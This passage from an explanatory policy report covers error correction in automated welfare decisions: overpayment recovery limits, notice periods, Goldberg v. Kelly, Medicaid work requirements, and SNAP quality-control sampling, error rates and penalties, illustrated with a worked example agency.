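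Social Security can collect overpayments from much further back. Arshad describes how SSA billed Temi Aina $11,681 for overpayments on her father's account that began in 2005, when she was 13. SSA kept two of her tax refunds and told her it would take money from her wages, before waiving the remaining balance in 2021. A bill introduced in Congress on 19 November 2026 would stop SSA from billing children in such cases and from collecting any overpayment unless it notified the person within six years of making the payment. Old debts are especially hard to dispute because people rarely keep payslips for that long. Robodebt made this problem familiar in Australia by claiming debts from past years.

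If the $6,000 debt were genuine, the two-year limit would cost the agency $3,600. According to minutes from the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, the country's family benefit funds detect only €4 billion of about €9.4 billion in overpayments. The look-back period does not explain all of that gap. One complaint was that the funds' software automatically uses only two years of data, so they cannot recover older fraudulent payments even where the law allows it. The funds could recover that money by changing the software, without lengthening the limit for honest mistakes.

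Exceptions for fraud are risky if software can make the finding, because a false accusation then also loosens or removes the limits that protect the person accused. In France a finding of fraud extends the look-back period from two years to five, in SNAP an intentional violation doubles the recovery rate, and in Social Security fraud removes the 50% limit. Michigan's system made thousands of false accusations. SSA tells its staff to check the records for a conviction, a court order, a civil penalty or a formal finding of fault before marking a debt as fraudulent. Any agency with a fraud exception needs at least that much human involvement.

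### Small debts and large ones

Since 20 March 2026, Australia's benefits agency has automatically waived new debts under A$250, according to Services Australia's *Improving how we support people with Centrelink debts* (2026). The previous limit was A$200. According to the Department of Social Services' *Changes to strengthen our social security system begin today*, the increase meant that the government would waive or never raise about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26, many of which would have cost more to collect than they were worth. Without such a rule, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) spent an estimated $4.6 million pursuing almost 16,000 small debts worth less than $2.6 million in total, according to its Office of the Inspector General.

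A waiver like this protects people from a fault that produces many small demands, which a weekly cap on money would let through. It does not help the person with the $6,000 debt.

For large debts, an agency can require an official to examine the evidence before any demand goes out. Published examples of such a threshold are hard to find, but the SSA audit suggests it would help. Four of the sampled debts led SSA to collect more than $39,000 that people did not owe. One was the $4,639 debt, so the other three must have averaged over $11,000. A $5,000 threshold would have required review of the debts that made up most of this money, but at least one person's debt would have fallen below it.

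The agency can set the threshold according to how many cases its officials have time to examine. If 3% of the invented agency's notices exceed $5,000, officials would examine 30 cases a week under a cap of 1,000 weekly notices. The threshold should apply to the total the agency says a person owes. Otherwise, the software could send one person three demands for $4,000 each without an official checking them. The official who examines a case should not be the person who entered the claim, since an employee's mistake led to the $104,189 debt.

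### Income that no deduction can touch

A cap on one kind of deduction does not guarantee that people have enough left to live on. In the UK, a single person aged 25 or over on Universal Credit has a standard allowance of £98 a week, and debt deductions at 15% take about £15 of it. A separate rule, the benefit cap, limits the total benefits a household with low earnings can receive. In May 2026 it cost affected households an average of £80 a week. Someone facing both reductions would have £3 a week left after rent, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A protected minimum floor in Universal Credit to cut deep child poverty* (2026).

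The foundation, an anti-poverty charity, proposes a floor of £83 a week, below which the two reductions together could not take payments. It estimates that about 140,000 households would gain an average of £80 a week, at a cost of £600 million to £700 million a year. It is updating its modelling and advises caution about these figures. Most of the cost would come from relaxing a deliberate policy rather than from limiting errors. A floor that applied only to debt recovery would cost much less.

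In the worked example, a $700 floor would limit the deduction to $100 a month even at the 50% rate. If another agency was already taking $60, only $40 more could be taken. The payment system has to enforce the floor, because the software that raises one debt may have no record of the others.

Even then, an agency may be able to collect the money elsewhere. SSA took Aina's tax refunds, and it instructs staff to use arrears owed to a returning claimant to pay off old debts. Since June 2026 DWP has been able to take money directly from people's bank accounts without a court order, according to New Law Journal's *New debt enforcement powers introduced* (2026). The *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*, which created that power, has rules on the size of deductions from bank accounts and wages that are separate from the 15% cap on Universal Credit. A floor protects someone's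 income only if it also covers refunds, arrears, wages and money already in the bank.

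## Making decisions reversible before they take effect

A per-person limit reduces how much money someone can lose to a wrongful decision, but a person who owes nothing shouldn't lose any. In a reversible-first design, the agency starts with steps it can undo, such as sending a letter, so that person can object before any money moves. The software makes as many errors as before, but the agency can correct more of them by withdrawing a letter.

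### From a flag to a final decision

For a debt notice, the process could have six steps.

| Step | What the agency can still undo | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the case | Everything | A few minutes of staff time |
| Ask the person | Everything except the worry | Reading the reply, and the person's time finding payslips |
| Give notice of a proposed debt | The proposal | A withdrawal letter |
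| Wait | The proposal | The same letter; meanwhile, genuine debts go uncollected |
| Act provisionally | Any deductions so far | A refund, plus any bank charges the deductions caused |
| Make the decision final | The debt, if somebody reopens the case | A full refund, though some losses may be permanent |

Missing data can justify a flag, which is an internal record that a case needs attention, but it is weak evidence for a decision. A new rule for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, reflects this. By January 2027 most states must require many adults to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, with an exemption for people who are too ill. States may look for evidence of illness in medical claims, but they must not treat a lack of claims as proof that someone is well, partly because claims data arrive late, according to *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement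 Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), issued by CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid.

The agency asks questions before giving notice so that it can learn relevant facts before committing to an answer. In 2025, HMRC suspended Child Benefit before asking claimants for information. It now gives them a month to reply.

An agency acts provisionally when it can return what it takes. For example, it might deduct a small amount each month and hold the money in a separate account, without sending the case to debt collectors. Suspending someone's whole benefit is provisional for the agency but not for the person, whose rent is still due.

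### The right to a hearing first

That difference decided a US court case. In the late 1960s, when New York City proposed to stop someone's welfare payments, it sent them a letter giving its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a senior official to review the file, and could send a written statement. If the official agreed with the proposal, payments stopped immediately. Recipients could then have a full hearing, and the city paid those who won all the money it had withheld. State rules required the hearing within 10 working days and a decision within another 12, but the officials' side conceded in court that this did not happen in practice.

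In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients had a constitutional right to a hearing before their payments stopped. A later hearing with back pay was not enough, because an eligible person could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to be able to speak in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding had to give reasons and could not have taken part in the original decision. The Court considered written objections unrealistic for most recipients, and that criticism would also apply to an agency that accepts objections only through an online form.

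Medicaid hearings must still meet the *Goldberg* standards. The table compares Medicaid's rules (eCFR, *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries*) with SNAP's (eCFR, *Notice of adverse action*; Code of Federal Regulations, 2025).

| | Medicaid | SNAP |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 10 days, or 5 for probable fraud | 10 days from mailing |
| When to appeal to keep benefits meanwhile | Before the action takes effect | Within the notice period |
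| Last chance to ask for a hearing | Set by the state, at most 90 days from mailing | 90 days after the action |
| If the person loses | The state may recover the cost | The state must claim the money back |

Ten days' notice leaves only five days to respond, because Medicaid's rules generally assume that a letter takes five days to arrive. A five-day fraud notice would therefore arrive on the day coverage ends. A state may restore coverage if the person appeals within ten days after coverage ends, but it normally must do so only if it failed to send the required notice.

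SNAP benefits continue during a timely appeal unless the household declines them or its approved period runs out. The state has 60 days to decide. A household that loses must repay the extra benefits it received while waiting, which could discourage people with good cases from appealing.

Both programmes make exceptions when the only dispute is about the law. SNAP also exempts mass changes from individual notices of adverse action unless they come from computer matches. These rules avoid pointless hearings when a legislature has actually cut a benefit. But if a programmer misreads the new law, the error could affect every household without any of them getting an individual notice. An agency should therefore test mass changes especially carefully.

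Medicaid's work requirement adds a longer stage before the ten-day notice. If a state cannot confirm that someone meets the requirement, it must give them 30 days after they receive a letter to provide evidence, and they stay covered during that time. The state must also check whether they qualify on other grounds. People who lose coverage can reapply immediately.

How much of the decision the state undoes depends on how the person challenges it. If someone sends missing documents after losing coverage, the state treats the documents as a new application dated the day they arrive. But someone who wins an appeal receives corrective payments going back to the date of the wrong decision, according to the National Health Law Program's *Recoupment Following an Adverse Medicaid Appeal*.

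Nebraska introduced the requirement early, in May 2026. Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) reports that the state's Medicaid director expected about 200 people to lose coverage on 1 August and said staff reviewed every denial several times. The 30-day period should have prevented any such losses for the first few months. However, PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* reports that the state wrongly removed someone at renewal during that time, which shows that a notice period protects people only if the system that ends their coverage enforces it.

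### What four weeks' notice changes

Suppose the invented agency gives four weeks' notice before a debt takes effect, and 60% of the people it wrongly accuses reply with evidence. In each faulty week, 600 of the 1,000 wrongly accused people reply and the agency cancels their debts. The other 400 debts take effect when the notice period ends. The agency discovers the fault just after sending the fifteenth weekly batch, when it can still withdraw the last four batches.

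| What happens to the wrongful notices | People | Amount demanded |
|---|---|---|
| The agency cancels the debt after a reply | 6,600 | $7.92 million |
| The agency withdraws the notice in time | 4,000 | $4.80 million |
| The debt takes effect | 4,400 | $5.28 million |

The harm falls from $18 million to $5.28 million, even though nobody discovers the fault any sooner. The replies should also speed up discovery, since 600 wrongly accused people now send evidence each week instead of the usual 60. Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring how often people challenge decisions, because a high rate may reveal a flaw in the system. If the agency recognised the fault just after sending the fourth batch, it could withdraw all the notices before any debt took effect.

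These figures assume that somebody reads the replies in time. The agency's staff can reopen only 300 cases a week. If the software finalised debts after four weeks whether or not anyone had read the reply, about 700 wrongful debts would take effect each week instead of 400. A reply should therefore pause the four-week period until an official has dealt with it.

Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose 80% of people who owe money also fail to reply. In an ordinary week, 3,960 people stay silent and only 40 of them, or 1%, owe nothing. In a faulty week, 3,600 people stay silent and 400 of them, or about 11%, owe nothing. If the agency treated silence as agreement, it would be wrong most often in the weeks when its software was faulty.

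The proportion may be much higher in real programmes. CMS assumes that about half of the people who lose Medicaid over incomplete paperwork still qualify. It lists late post and confusing forms among the reasons they lose coverage, though it also expects people who are improperly enrolled or have other insurance not to reply. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that 53% of the people the state removed at renewal in September 2025, before its work requirement began, had not completed the process. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reports that paperwork has also driven the losses since then.

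The agency could telephone people who do not reply. If it reached half of the wrongly accused, the number of wrongful debts that took effect over the 15 weeks would fall from 4,400 to 2,200, and their value to $2.64 million. But staff would have to call all 3,600 people who did not reply each week, because they would not know who was innocent. At ten minutes a call, that would take about 16 full-time employees. Checking other government records first, as HMRC did with payroll data in its pilot, would shorten the list.

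The agency could begin with small deductions for people it still cannot reach. At $80 a month, someone who owes nothing loses $240 in the first three months instead of $1,200. Some people will overlook a deduction that small, so every deduction needs its own letter explaining how to object.

### Harm that a refund cannot repay

A refund cannot restore a lost home, and restored health coverage may come too late. Pradhan (2026), in *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, reports that shortly after doctors found Eli McCreary of Omaha had kidney cancer, a hospital told him he had lost his Medicaid coverage. A state can restore coverage retroactively and pay old bills, but that does not make up for missed treatment. Medicaid rules require states to offer faster hearings when the normal wait could endanger someone's life or health. An agency can apply the same principle earlier by having an official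 examine the evidence before any action that could leave someone without a home or medical care.

A false fraud record can cause further harm after the agency has corrected its own file. Michigan's false accusations also led to withheld wages and seized tax refunds before people could explain, according to archived guidance from the Biden White House. The guidance calls for a corrected decision to reach every part of the system and reverse the earlier consequences. To do that, an agency must know who received the accusation. It is safer to share a fraud flag only once the decision is final, and to record every recipient after that.

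### Building an undo into the software

Software engineers keep decisions reversible in several ways. In draft mode, a program prepares a batch of notices but sends nothing until someone releases them. With a delayed commit, such as a four-week notice period, the system accepts a decision now and carries it out later, so anyone with authority can cancel it in between. Soft deletion hides a closed case without erasing it, so staff can restore it. Versioned records keep the old entry whenever someone changes a file, so the agency can see what it knew on the day of a decision.

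A bulk undo reverses every decision that shares a fault. In the running example, the agency sends 75,000 notices in 15 weeks. If it does not know which ones relied on the faulty data match, staff have to reopen all of them, which would take nearly five years at 300 a week. If the agency saves the version of the rules and a copy of the data with each notice, it can correct the match and rerun the cases, which would find about 13,500 wrongful debts. The other 1,500 come from the ordinary 2% error rate, so finding them would still depend on replies and appeals.

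The agency then has to find everyone affected. Some people will have moved or died, and others will have paid in full and closed their cases. The record for each debt should include every later step, such as a deduction, a seized tax refund or a referral to another agency, because each has to be reversed separately. An AI agent's actions are even harder to undo if they extend into other organisations' systems.

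Finally, officials need legal authority to reopen cases without waiting for appeals, and a budget for refunds. If people had 90 days from mailing to request a hearing, the deadline would have passed for the first two batches by the time the agency discovered the fault in week 15. That would leave 2,000 wrongly accused people with no right to a hearing. SNAP is less strict because states must treat late requests as claims for lost benefits. Both programmes allow group hearings when the dispute is only about law or policy, but people still have to ask for them.

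A bulk undo is itself a large set of automated decisions and can go wrong, so it should only cancel or reduce debts. If the rerun shows that someone owes more, the agency should start again with a new notice. Landau and colleagues recommend using realistic cases to test the means of challenging decisions, both before launch and after significant changes. An agency could test its bulk undo at the same time. It could put 1,000 invented wrongful debts into a copy of the system and measure how long staff take to find and reverse them all, including the refunds.

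### What delay costs

Notice periods let improper payments continue. Justice Hugo Black objected in his dissent in *Goldberg* that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing. The majority accepted that hearings would cost more and that the state would probably never recover these payments. It replied that agencies could reduce the cost by holding hearings promptly and using staff well.

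The cost of giving notice depends on what the agency is delaying. In an ordinary week, the invented agency sends 4,900 correct debt notices worth $5.88 million. Collecting that money four weeks later costs about $23,000 in interest at 5% a year, while replies save 60 people from wrongful demands totalling $72,000. Some debtors will disappear during the delay and staff have to read the replies, but giving notice is still fairly cheap.

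Terminations are much more expensive to delay. Suppose the same agency ended 5,000 benefits a week, each worth $800 a month. Four more weeks of payments to the 4,900 ineligible people would cost about $3.6 million. If the 60 people who replied would otherwise have waited six months for a correction, notice would save them $288,000 in total. At the faulty error rate of 20%, the cost and the savings would be almost equal, at about $2.95 million and $2.88 million.

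In ordinary weeks, giving four weeks' notice of a termination seems to cost more money than it saves. But the agency does not know in advance which weeks are ordinary, and a month without income harms a destitute person far more than losing the same sum harms the treasury. For continuing benefits, a shorter notice period is a reasonable compromise. Ten days would cost about $1.3 million per weekly batch, though fewer people would reply in time. The notice period can be longer for collecting old debts.

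Black also predicted that agencies would investigate applicants exhaustively before enrolling them, because removing them later would be so difficult. Medicaid's work requirement causes a similar delay because applicants, like people already enrolled, get 30 days to provide missing evidence. CMS lets states exceed the usual 45-day limit on deciding an application when that wait makes a delay unavoidable. People already enrolled keep their coverage during the 30 days, but applicants may have none. Approving applicants provisionally would cover them while they wait, but the state might never recover what it spent on those who turned out to be ineligible.

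## Running a standing random audit: the SNAP example

Notice periods and appeals reveal errors only when the people affected respond, and many never do. A sampled audit does not depend on complaints. If staff select decisions at random, so that each has a known chance of being picked, the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate across the whole programme. Picking the most suspicious cases finds more errors but does not provide that estimate.

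Jerry Mashaw, an American law professor, argued for this approach in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), four years after *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Few welfare claimants appeal, and those who do are not typical, so an agency learns little from hearings about the rest of its decisions. Mashaw wanted agencies to use statistical quality control as well, measuring their accuracy and correcting the causes of error. A sample does nothing directly for a wronged person whose case is not in it, so it can't replace the right to a hearing.

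SNAP has a long-running audit of this kind. Its reviews of paid cases have changed little since 1984, according to USDA's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023). States decide who receives benefits and how much, so they also carry out the first round of reviews.

### How states choose the cases

Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that received benefits (active cases) and another of decisions to deny, suspend or terminate benefits (negative cases). The second sample can catch households the state wrongly turned away, which would not appear in a sample of current recipients.

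The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 275.11 Sampling* sets the minimum sample sizes. A state with at least 60,000 households on SNAP must select 2,400 active cases a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to challenge its error rate over the sample's size. A state with at least 5,000 negative decisions a month must select 800 a year, or 680 with the same promise. The smallest states must select 300 active and 150 negative cases.

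| | Active cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sample in a large state | 1,020 or 2,400 | 680 or 800 |
| Federal re-check in a large state | 400 | 160 |
| What the rate measures | Share of benefit dollars paid in error | Share of decisions with any fault |
| National rate | 10.62% in fiscal 2025 | 43.81% in fiscal 2024 |

USDA recommends that states draw the sample by starting at a random point in the list and taking cases at a fixed interval. A state that had 850,000 households on its list and needed 85 cases in a month would take every 10,000th. If a reviewer cannot complete a case, the state may not substitute another. Otherwise reviewers could replace hard-to-trace households, whose payments may be more likely to be wrong.

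Some decisions never enter the samples. States leave out households under investigation for fraud and active cases where benefits are continuing during an appeal. They also leave out people whose benefits stopped because their approved period ran out, so the audit can miss eligible people who did not manage to renew. Neither sample covers debt notices, so an agency like the invented one would need a separate sample for those.

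### Investigating each case again

For an active case, the reviewer examines one month. The reviewer normally interviews the household in person, contacts outsiders such as employers, banks or neighbours, and verifies everything that affects the benefit, then calculates the correct amount and compares it with what the state paid.

If the difference is larger than a set tolerance, the reviewer makes a second comparison by correcting any mistakes in the state's most recent decision to approve or renew the household and recalculating the benefit. The smaller of the two differences counts as the error. In 2015 USDA's inspector general recommended dropping this two-part test, and USDA proposed doing so in 2023.

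An error found in the audit does not always mean that the original official was careless. *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), a guide from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, points out that reviewers have more time and may see evidence that did not exist when the official decided. In fiscal 2023, agencies caused 57% of the errors by value and recipients 42%, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025).

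Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, estimate that thorough reviews cost about $100 million a year. States completed about 45,900 active reviews in fiscal 2023, so each cost roughly $2,200. The reviews can also hurt the people in the sample, because states must report any overpayment they find to the office that collects debts, and a household that refuses to cooperate with a federal reviewer loses its benefits.

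Federal staff then re-check some of the state's work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*, they aim to review 400 completed active cases and 160 negative ones in large states. They also look at the active cases that the state could not complete. A state that disagrees with a finding can ask for an arbitrator who took no part in the re-check.

The re-check makes a large difference in some states. In fiscal 2023, New Jersey reported a payment error rate of 29.10%, but the official rate was 35.70%. Idaho reported faults in 6.77% of its negative decisions, while the federal figure was 16.50%. Nationally, the re-check raised the payment error rate only from 11.02% to 11.68%.

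For negative cases, federal reviewers mainly check whether the household's file supports the decision. This would catch a denial with no evidence behind it, but might miss one based on a faulty data match, because the file would appear to justify it. An agency that automates adverse actions should therefore also interview people in its negative sample and check the data against an outside source.

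### From cases to an error rate

The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits paid, so the two kinds of error do not cancel out. In fiscal 2026, reviewers ignore errors of $58 a month or less but count the full amount of any larger error.

Suppose ten households each receive $300. One was overpaid by $100, another was underpaid by $80, and a third was overpaid by $50. The third error is within the tolerance, so it isn't counted. The other two total $180, which gives an error rate of $180 ÷ $3,000 = 6%. Measured by number of cases, the rate would be 20%, because two of the ten payments had errors above the tolerance. The official calculation also adjusts for the results of the federal re-check and for incomplete reviews.

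The tolerance therefore affects the result even if officials make the same decisions. Better Government Lab's *SNAP PER Cost Share Projection* describes a proposal in Congress to remove the tolerance. In the example, removing it would raise the rate from 6% to 7.7%.

USDA (2026) reported a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion, down from 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). Neither figure measures fraud. Most of the errors are overpayments, which accounted for 10.03 of the 11.68 percentage points in fiscal 2023.

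The rate for negative cases is much higher. It was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). But this rate counts a decision as faulty if anything was wrong with the outcome, procedure, notice or timing. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 44.5% rate for fiscal 2023. The decision was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and reviewers lacked the information to judge another 2%. In most of the other faulty cases, the state had reached an accurate decision but mishandled the procedure or the notice.

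Some of those procedural faults are serious. In 7% of cases the state sent no notice, so people may not have known they could appeal. A wrong date on a letter is much less harmful. A single rate for all these faults makes it hard to tell whether a state is turning away eligible people. An agency should report the share of wrongful decisions separately from the share of defective notices.

States made errors in about the same share of cases when they paid benefits as when they refused or stopped them. About 16% of active cases in fiscal 2023 had a payment error above the tolerance, and 17% of negative decisions were inaccurate. The harm differs, though, because an underpaid household still receives some benefits, unlike one wrongly turned away.

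### What a sample can detect

If 10% of cases are wrong, a sample of 1,020 will give a result within about 1.8 percentage points of the true rate 95 times in 100 (1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,020)). A single month's share of that sample is only 85 cases, and its margin is about 6.4 points.

| Cases reviewed | Margin if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|
| 85 (one month of the smaller sample) | ±6.4 points |
| 200 (one month of the larger sample) | ±4.2 points |
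| 1,020 | ±1.8 points |
| 2,400 | ±1.2 points |

The number of cases an audit needs hardly depends on the size of the programme. California had about 3 million households on SNAP in fiscal 2023 and Wisconsin had 370,000, but a sample of 1,020 cases would give nearly the same margin of error in either state. A small agency therefore has to review a larger share of its decisions than a large one to get the same precision. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews.

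These margins are for a simple count of wrong cases. SNAP's payment error rate is less precise because a few large errors can change it considerably, and because the official figure depends on the smaller federal sample. Bauer and Schanzenbach put the average standard error for a state at about 1.1 points, which gives a margin of about 2.2 points either way.

A monthly sample of 85 is large enough to detect a very bad fault. If the invented agency audited that many debt notices, it would expect to find one or two wrongful notices in an ordinary month and about 17 after its data match broke. A smaller change is much harder to detect. If the error rate rose from 10% to 15%, the result would exceed the usual range in only about two months out of five.

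Rare faults are even harder to detect. If a programming error affected one household in every thousand, a state with a million households would have 1,000 victims, and a year's sample of 1,020 would have about a 36% chance of missing them all. If one did appear, it would look like an isolated mistake unless the reviewer traced its cause.

The official results, which measure a state's performance, also arrive far too late to stop a fault. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, and USDA published the rates on 24 June 2026, about 90 weeks later. If the invented agency followed a similar timetable, a fault that began on the first day could produce 90,000 wrongful notices demanding a total of $108 million before the results were published.

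States can look at their own findings before USDA publishes the annual error rate. New Jersey's payment error rate rose from 6.24% in fiscal 2022 to 35.70% in fiscal 2023, and the state overpaid about $548 million that year. It completed about 67 active reviews a month. At that year's 31% case error rate, about 21 of those would have contained an error, so the monthly results should have shown a serious problem long before the annual rate came out. To detect problems with a random audit, an agency has to finish reviews within days or weeks and send the results to someone who can stop the system.

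### Penalties for payment errors

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, when fiscal 2028 begins, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of that cost. The threshold is in effect a tolerance for error. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) shows where states would stand relative to the threshold based on their fiscal 2025 rates.

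| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | None at first, then 15% if the rate stays above 10% | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

States may use either their 2025 or their 2026 rate for the first year. After that, the charge depends on the rate from three years earlier. According to Ballotpedia, the delay for the worst performers applies if the error rate multiplied by 1.5 exceeds 20%. A rate that high in 2025 postpones the charge until fiscal 2029, and a rate that high in 2026 postpones it until fiscal 2030. A state with a 13% error rate could therefore save money temporarily by making more mistakes.

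The bands are also narrow compared with the uncertainty in the rates. Missouri had an error rate of 8.7% in fiscal 2025 and pays about $1.5 billion in benefits a year, so it could owe $150 million (Lieb 2026, *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon*). If the margin of error is the same as in 2023, about 2.3 points, Missouri's true rate could be between 6.4% and 11.0%, and the charge for those rates would range from $75 million to $225 million.

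An older penalty, still in force, makes some allowance for chance. A state becomes liable only if there is a 95% probability that its error rate exceeded 105% of the national rate, and only if this happens two years in a row. The penalties are also smaller. Pennsylvania's liability for fiscal 2023 was $39.5 million, whereas 15% of its benefits would have been about $558 million. An agency that attaches consequences to an audit should copy the older rule and act only when sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

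Neither penalty applies to wrongful denials. Suppose a state has 100 doubtful applications, each for $300 a month, and half the applicants are eligible. If it approves them all, it overpays $15,000 a month and its payment error rate rises. If it rejects them all, it makes no payment errors, but 50 eligible households get nothing. Those denials can appear only in the error rate for negative cases, which carries no financial penalty.

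There is no clear evidence yet that states are responding in this way. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and Rosenbaum and colleagues suspect that pressure to reduce payment errors is part of the reason. *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) tested this explanation and found no link between the strength of a state's incentive and the fall in its caseload. New work requirements took effect during the same period and could also have reduced the caseload. The negative-case rates for fiscal 2026 will test the explanation more directly by showing whether wrongful denials increased.

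Supporters of the cost share argue that states need a financial reason to be accurate when someone else pays. AEI's *SNAP's New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool* takes that view, though it estimates that states could together owe up to $11 billion a year if they do not improve. In December 2026 the dispute was before Congress. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, opposed any delay, while governors and other state and local officials asked for one in the National Governors Association's *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (2026).

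Delaying the charge would not correct the imbalance between the two kinds of error. If Congress keeps the penalty, it should also penalise wrongful denials, based on how often the decision itself was wrong rather than on the combined rate, which also counts defective letters.

### How states biased the results

States have distorted this audit before, when much less money depended on it. In the early 2010s, USDA paid bonuses to states that performed well, which gave them a reason to report fewer errors. After an audit by its inspector general and a separate study raised doubts about the figures, USDA examined all 53 state and territorial systems between April 2015 and September 2016 and could validate only 11. USDA published no payment error rates for fiscal 2015 or 2016.

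States lowered their error rates in several ways. More than half used committees to discuss errors and reduce them before sending cases to federal reviewers, although USDA had expressly prohibited this. Some state reviewers chose a convenient number of weeks or months when calculating a household's income, to bring the result closer to what the state had paid. States also recorded cases as incomplete to keep errors out of the rate, and managers pressured reviewers to confirm the original decision.

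Between 2017 and 2021, the US Justice Department settled with eight states over allegations that they had biased their reviews, in breach of the False Claims Act. It also settled with a contractor that had worked for all eight. Random selection cannot solve this problem, because a state can draw a random sample and still get a false error rate if its reviewers excuse the errors they find.

The national payment error rate rose from 3.66% in fiscal 2014 to 6.30% in fiscal 2017, the first year for which USDA published rates after the clean-up. Florida's rose from 0.42% to 6.42%. Some of the increase may reflect worse decisions over those three years, and a few states' rates fell. But an increase that large, after USDA had retrained every reviewer, suggests that many of the earlier rates were too low.

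Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. USDA's 2023 proposal would also stop reviewers from reporting to the managers who oversee eligibility decisions. That separation is even more important now that a small change in the error rate can cost a state tens of millions of dollars. Incomplete reviews remain a weakness. States completed about 84% of active reviews in fiscal 2023, but Delaware completed only 42%, and USDA assigned it an error rate of 22.80% instead of the 13.88% it had reported.

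### Whether reviewing decisions makes them better

Measuring errors honestly still may not improve decisions. For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears US veterans' appeals over benefits, randomly selected 5% of its draft decisions for quality review. Lawyers read these drafts before the Board issued them and wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. The judge could then correct the draft.

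*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and colleagues, 2019) used the random selection to compare reviewed decisions with the others, drawing on data from nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court overturned the Board. The Board's internal records suggest this was because the review team also produced the accuracy figure that the Board used as a performance measure, and meeting that target conflicted with finding and correcting errors.

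The comparison could not detect a benefit that reached every judge equally, such as better training prompted by the reviews. It does show that having a second lawyer review a case did not make the decision noticeably more likely to survive an appeal. An agency can test its own audit more directly by including decisions it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

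## Choosing which decisions people review

An agency with enough staff to re-examine 200 decisions a week has to choose which 200. It can draw them at random or use a rule or model to pick those most likely to be wrong. Targeted reviews find more errors, but they can miss faults that nobody predicted.

### 200 reviews from 5,000 notices

Suppose the invented agency is in one of its faulty weeks, when 1,000 of its 5,000 debt notices are wrongful. A risk model flags 1,000 notices as suspicious, and 400 of those (40%) are wrongful. Of the 4,000 notices it does not flag, 600 (15%) are wrongful. For the table, suppose also that reviewers recognise every wrongful notice they see.

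| Which notices staff review | Wrongful notices found | Estimated error rate for all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random from all notices | 40 | 20%, ±5.5 points |
| 200 at random from the flagged notices | 80 | Anywhere from 8% to 88% |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged | 55 | 20%, ±5.9 points |
| 190 flagged and 10 unflagged | About 78 | 20%, ±18 points |

Reviewing only flagged notices finds twice as many errors as reviewing a random selection, but it provides no information about the other 4,000 notices. If the agency estimated that 400 flagged notices were wrongful, the overall share of wrongful notices could be anywhere from 8%, if every unflagged notice were correct, to 88%, if every one were wrongful.

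Now suppose a second fault makes another 500 notices wrongful, all of them unflagged. The fully targeted audit would still find about 80 errors, so it would not reveal the new fault. The random audit would find about 60 instead of 40. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI-assisted SNAP reviews, shows a similar limit to reviewing only flagged cases. It assumes that AI can detect only some types of error. Even when the AI flagged every error of those types, reviewing flagged cases alone brought only 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27.

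When errors share a cause, an audit helps people mostly by revealing that cause. Targeting helps more people directly, because staff can withdraw each wrongful notice they find, but in the faulty week, withdrawing 80 notices instead of 40 still leaves more than 900 wrongful notices in place. Finding the fault a week earlier would prevent about 900 wrongful notices, since 100 are wrongful even in an ordinary week.

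### Weighting the results

The third row of the table combines the two methods. Staff draw 100 notices at random from the flagged group and 100 at random from the rest, and find 40 errors in the flagged notices and 15 in the others. The combined rate of 55 errors in 200 reviews, or 27.5%, overstates the error rate among all notices because flagged notices are overrepresented in the sample.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by multiplying each error by the inverse of its case's chance of selection. A flagged notice had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each error in that group counts as 10. An unflagged notice had a 1 in 40 chance, so each error there counts as 40:

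**(40 × 10) + (15 × 40) = 1,000 wrongful notices, or 20% of 5,000**

Each week's estimate will be somewhat too high or too low, but over many weeks the estimates average out to the true rate. The method works only if every notice has some chance of selection and the agency records that chance. If staff pick cases that look interesting, nobody can calculate the weights.

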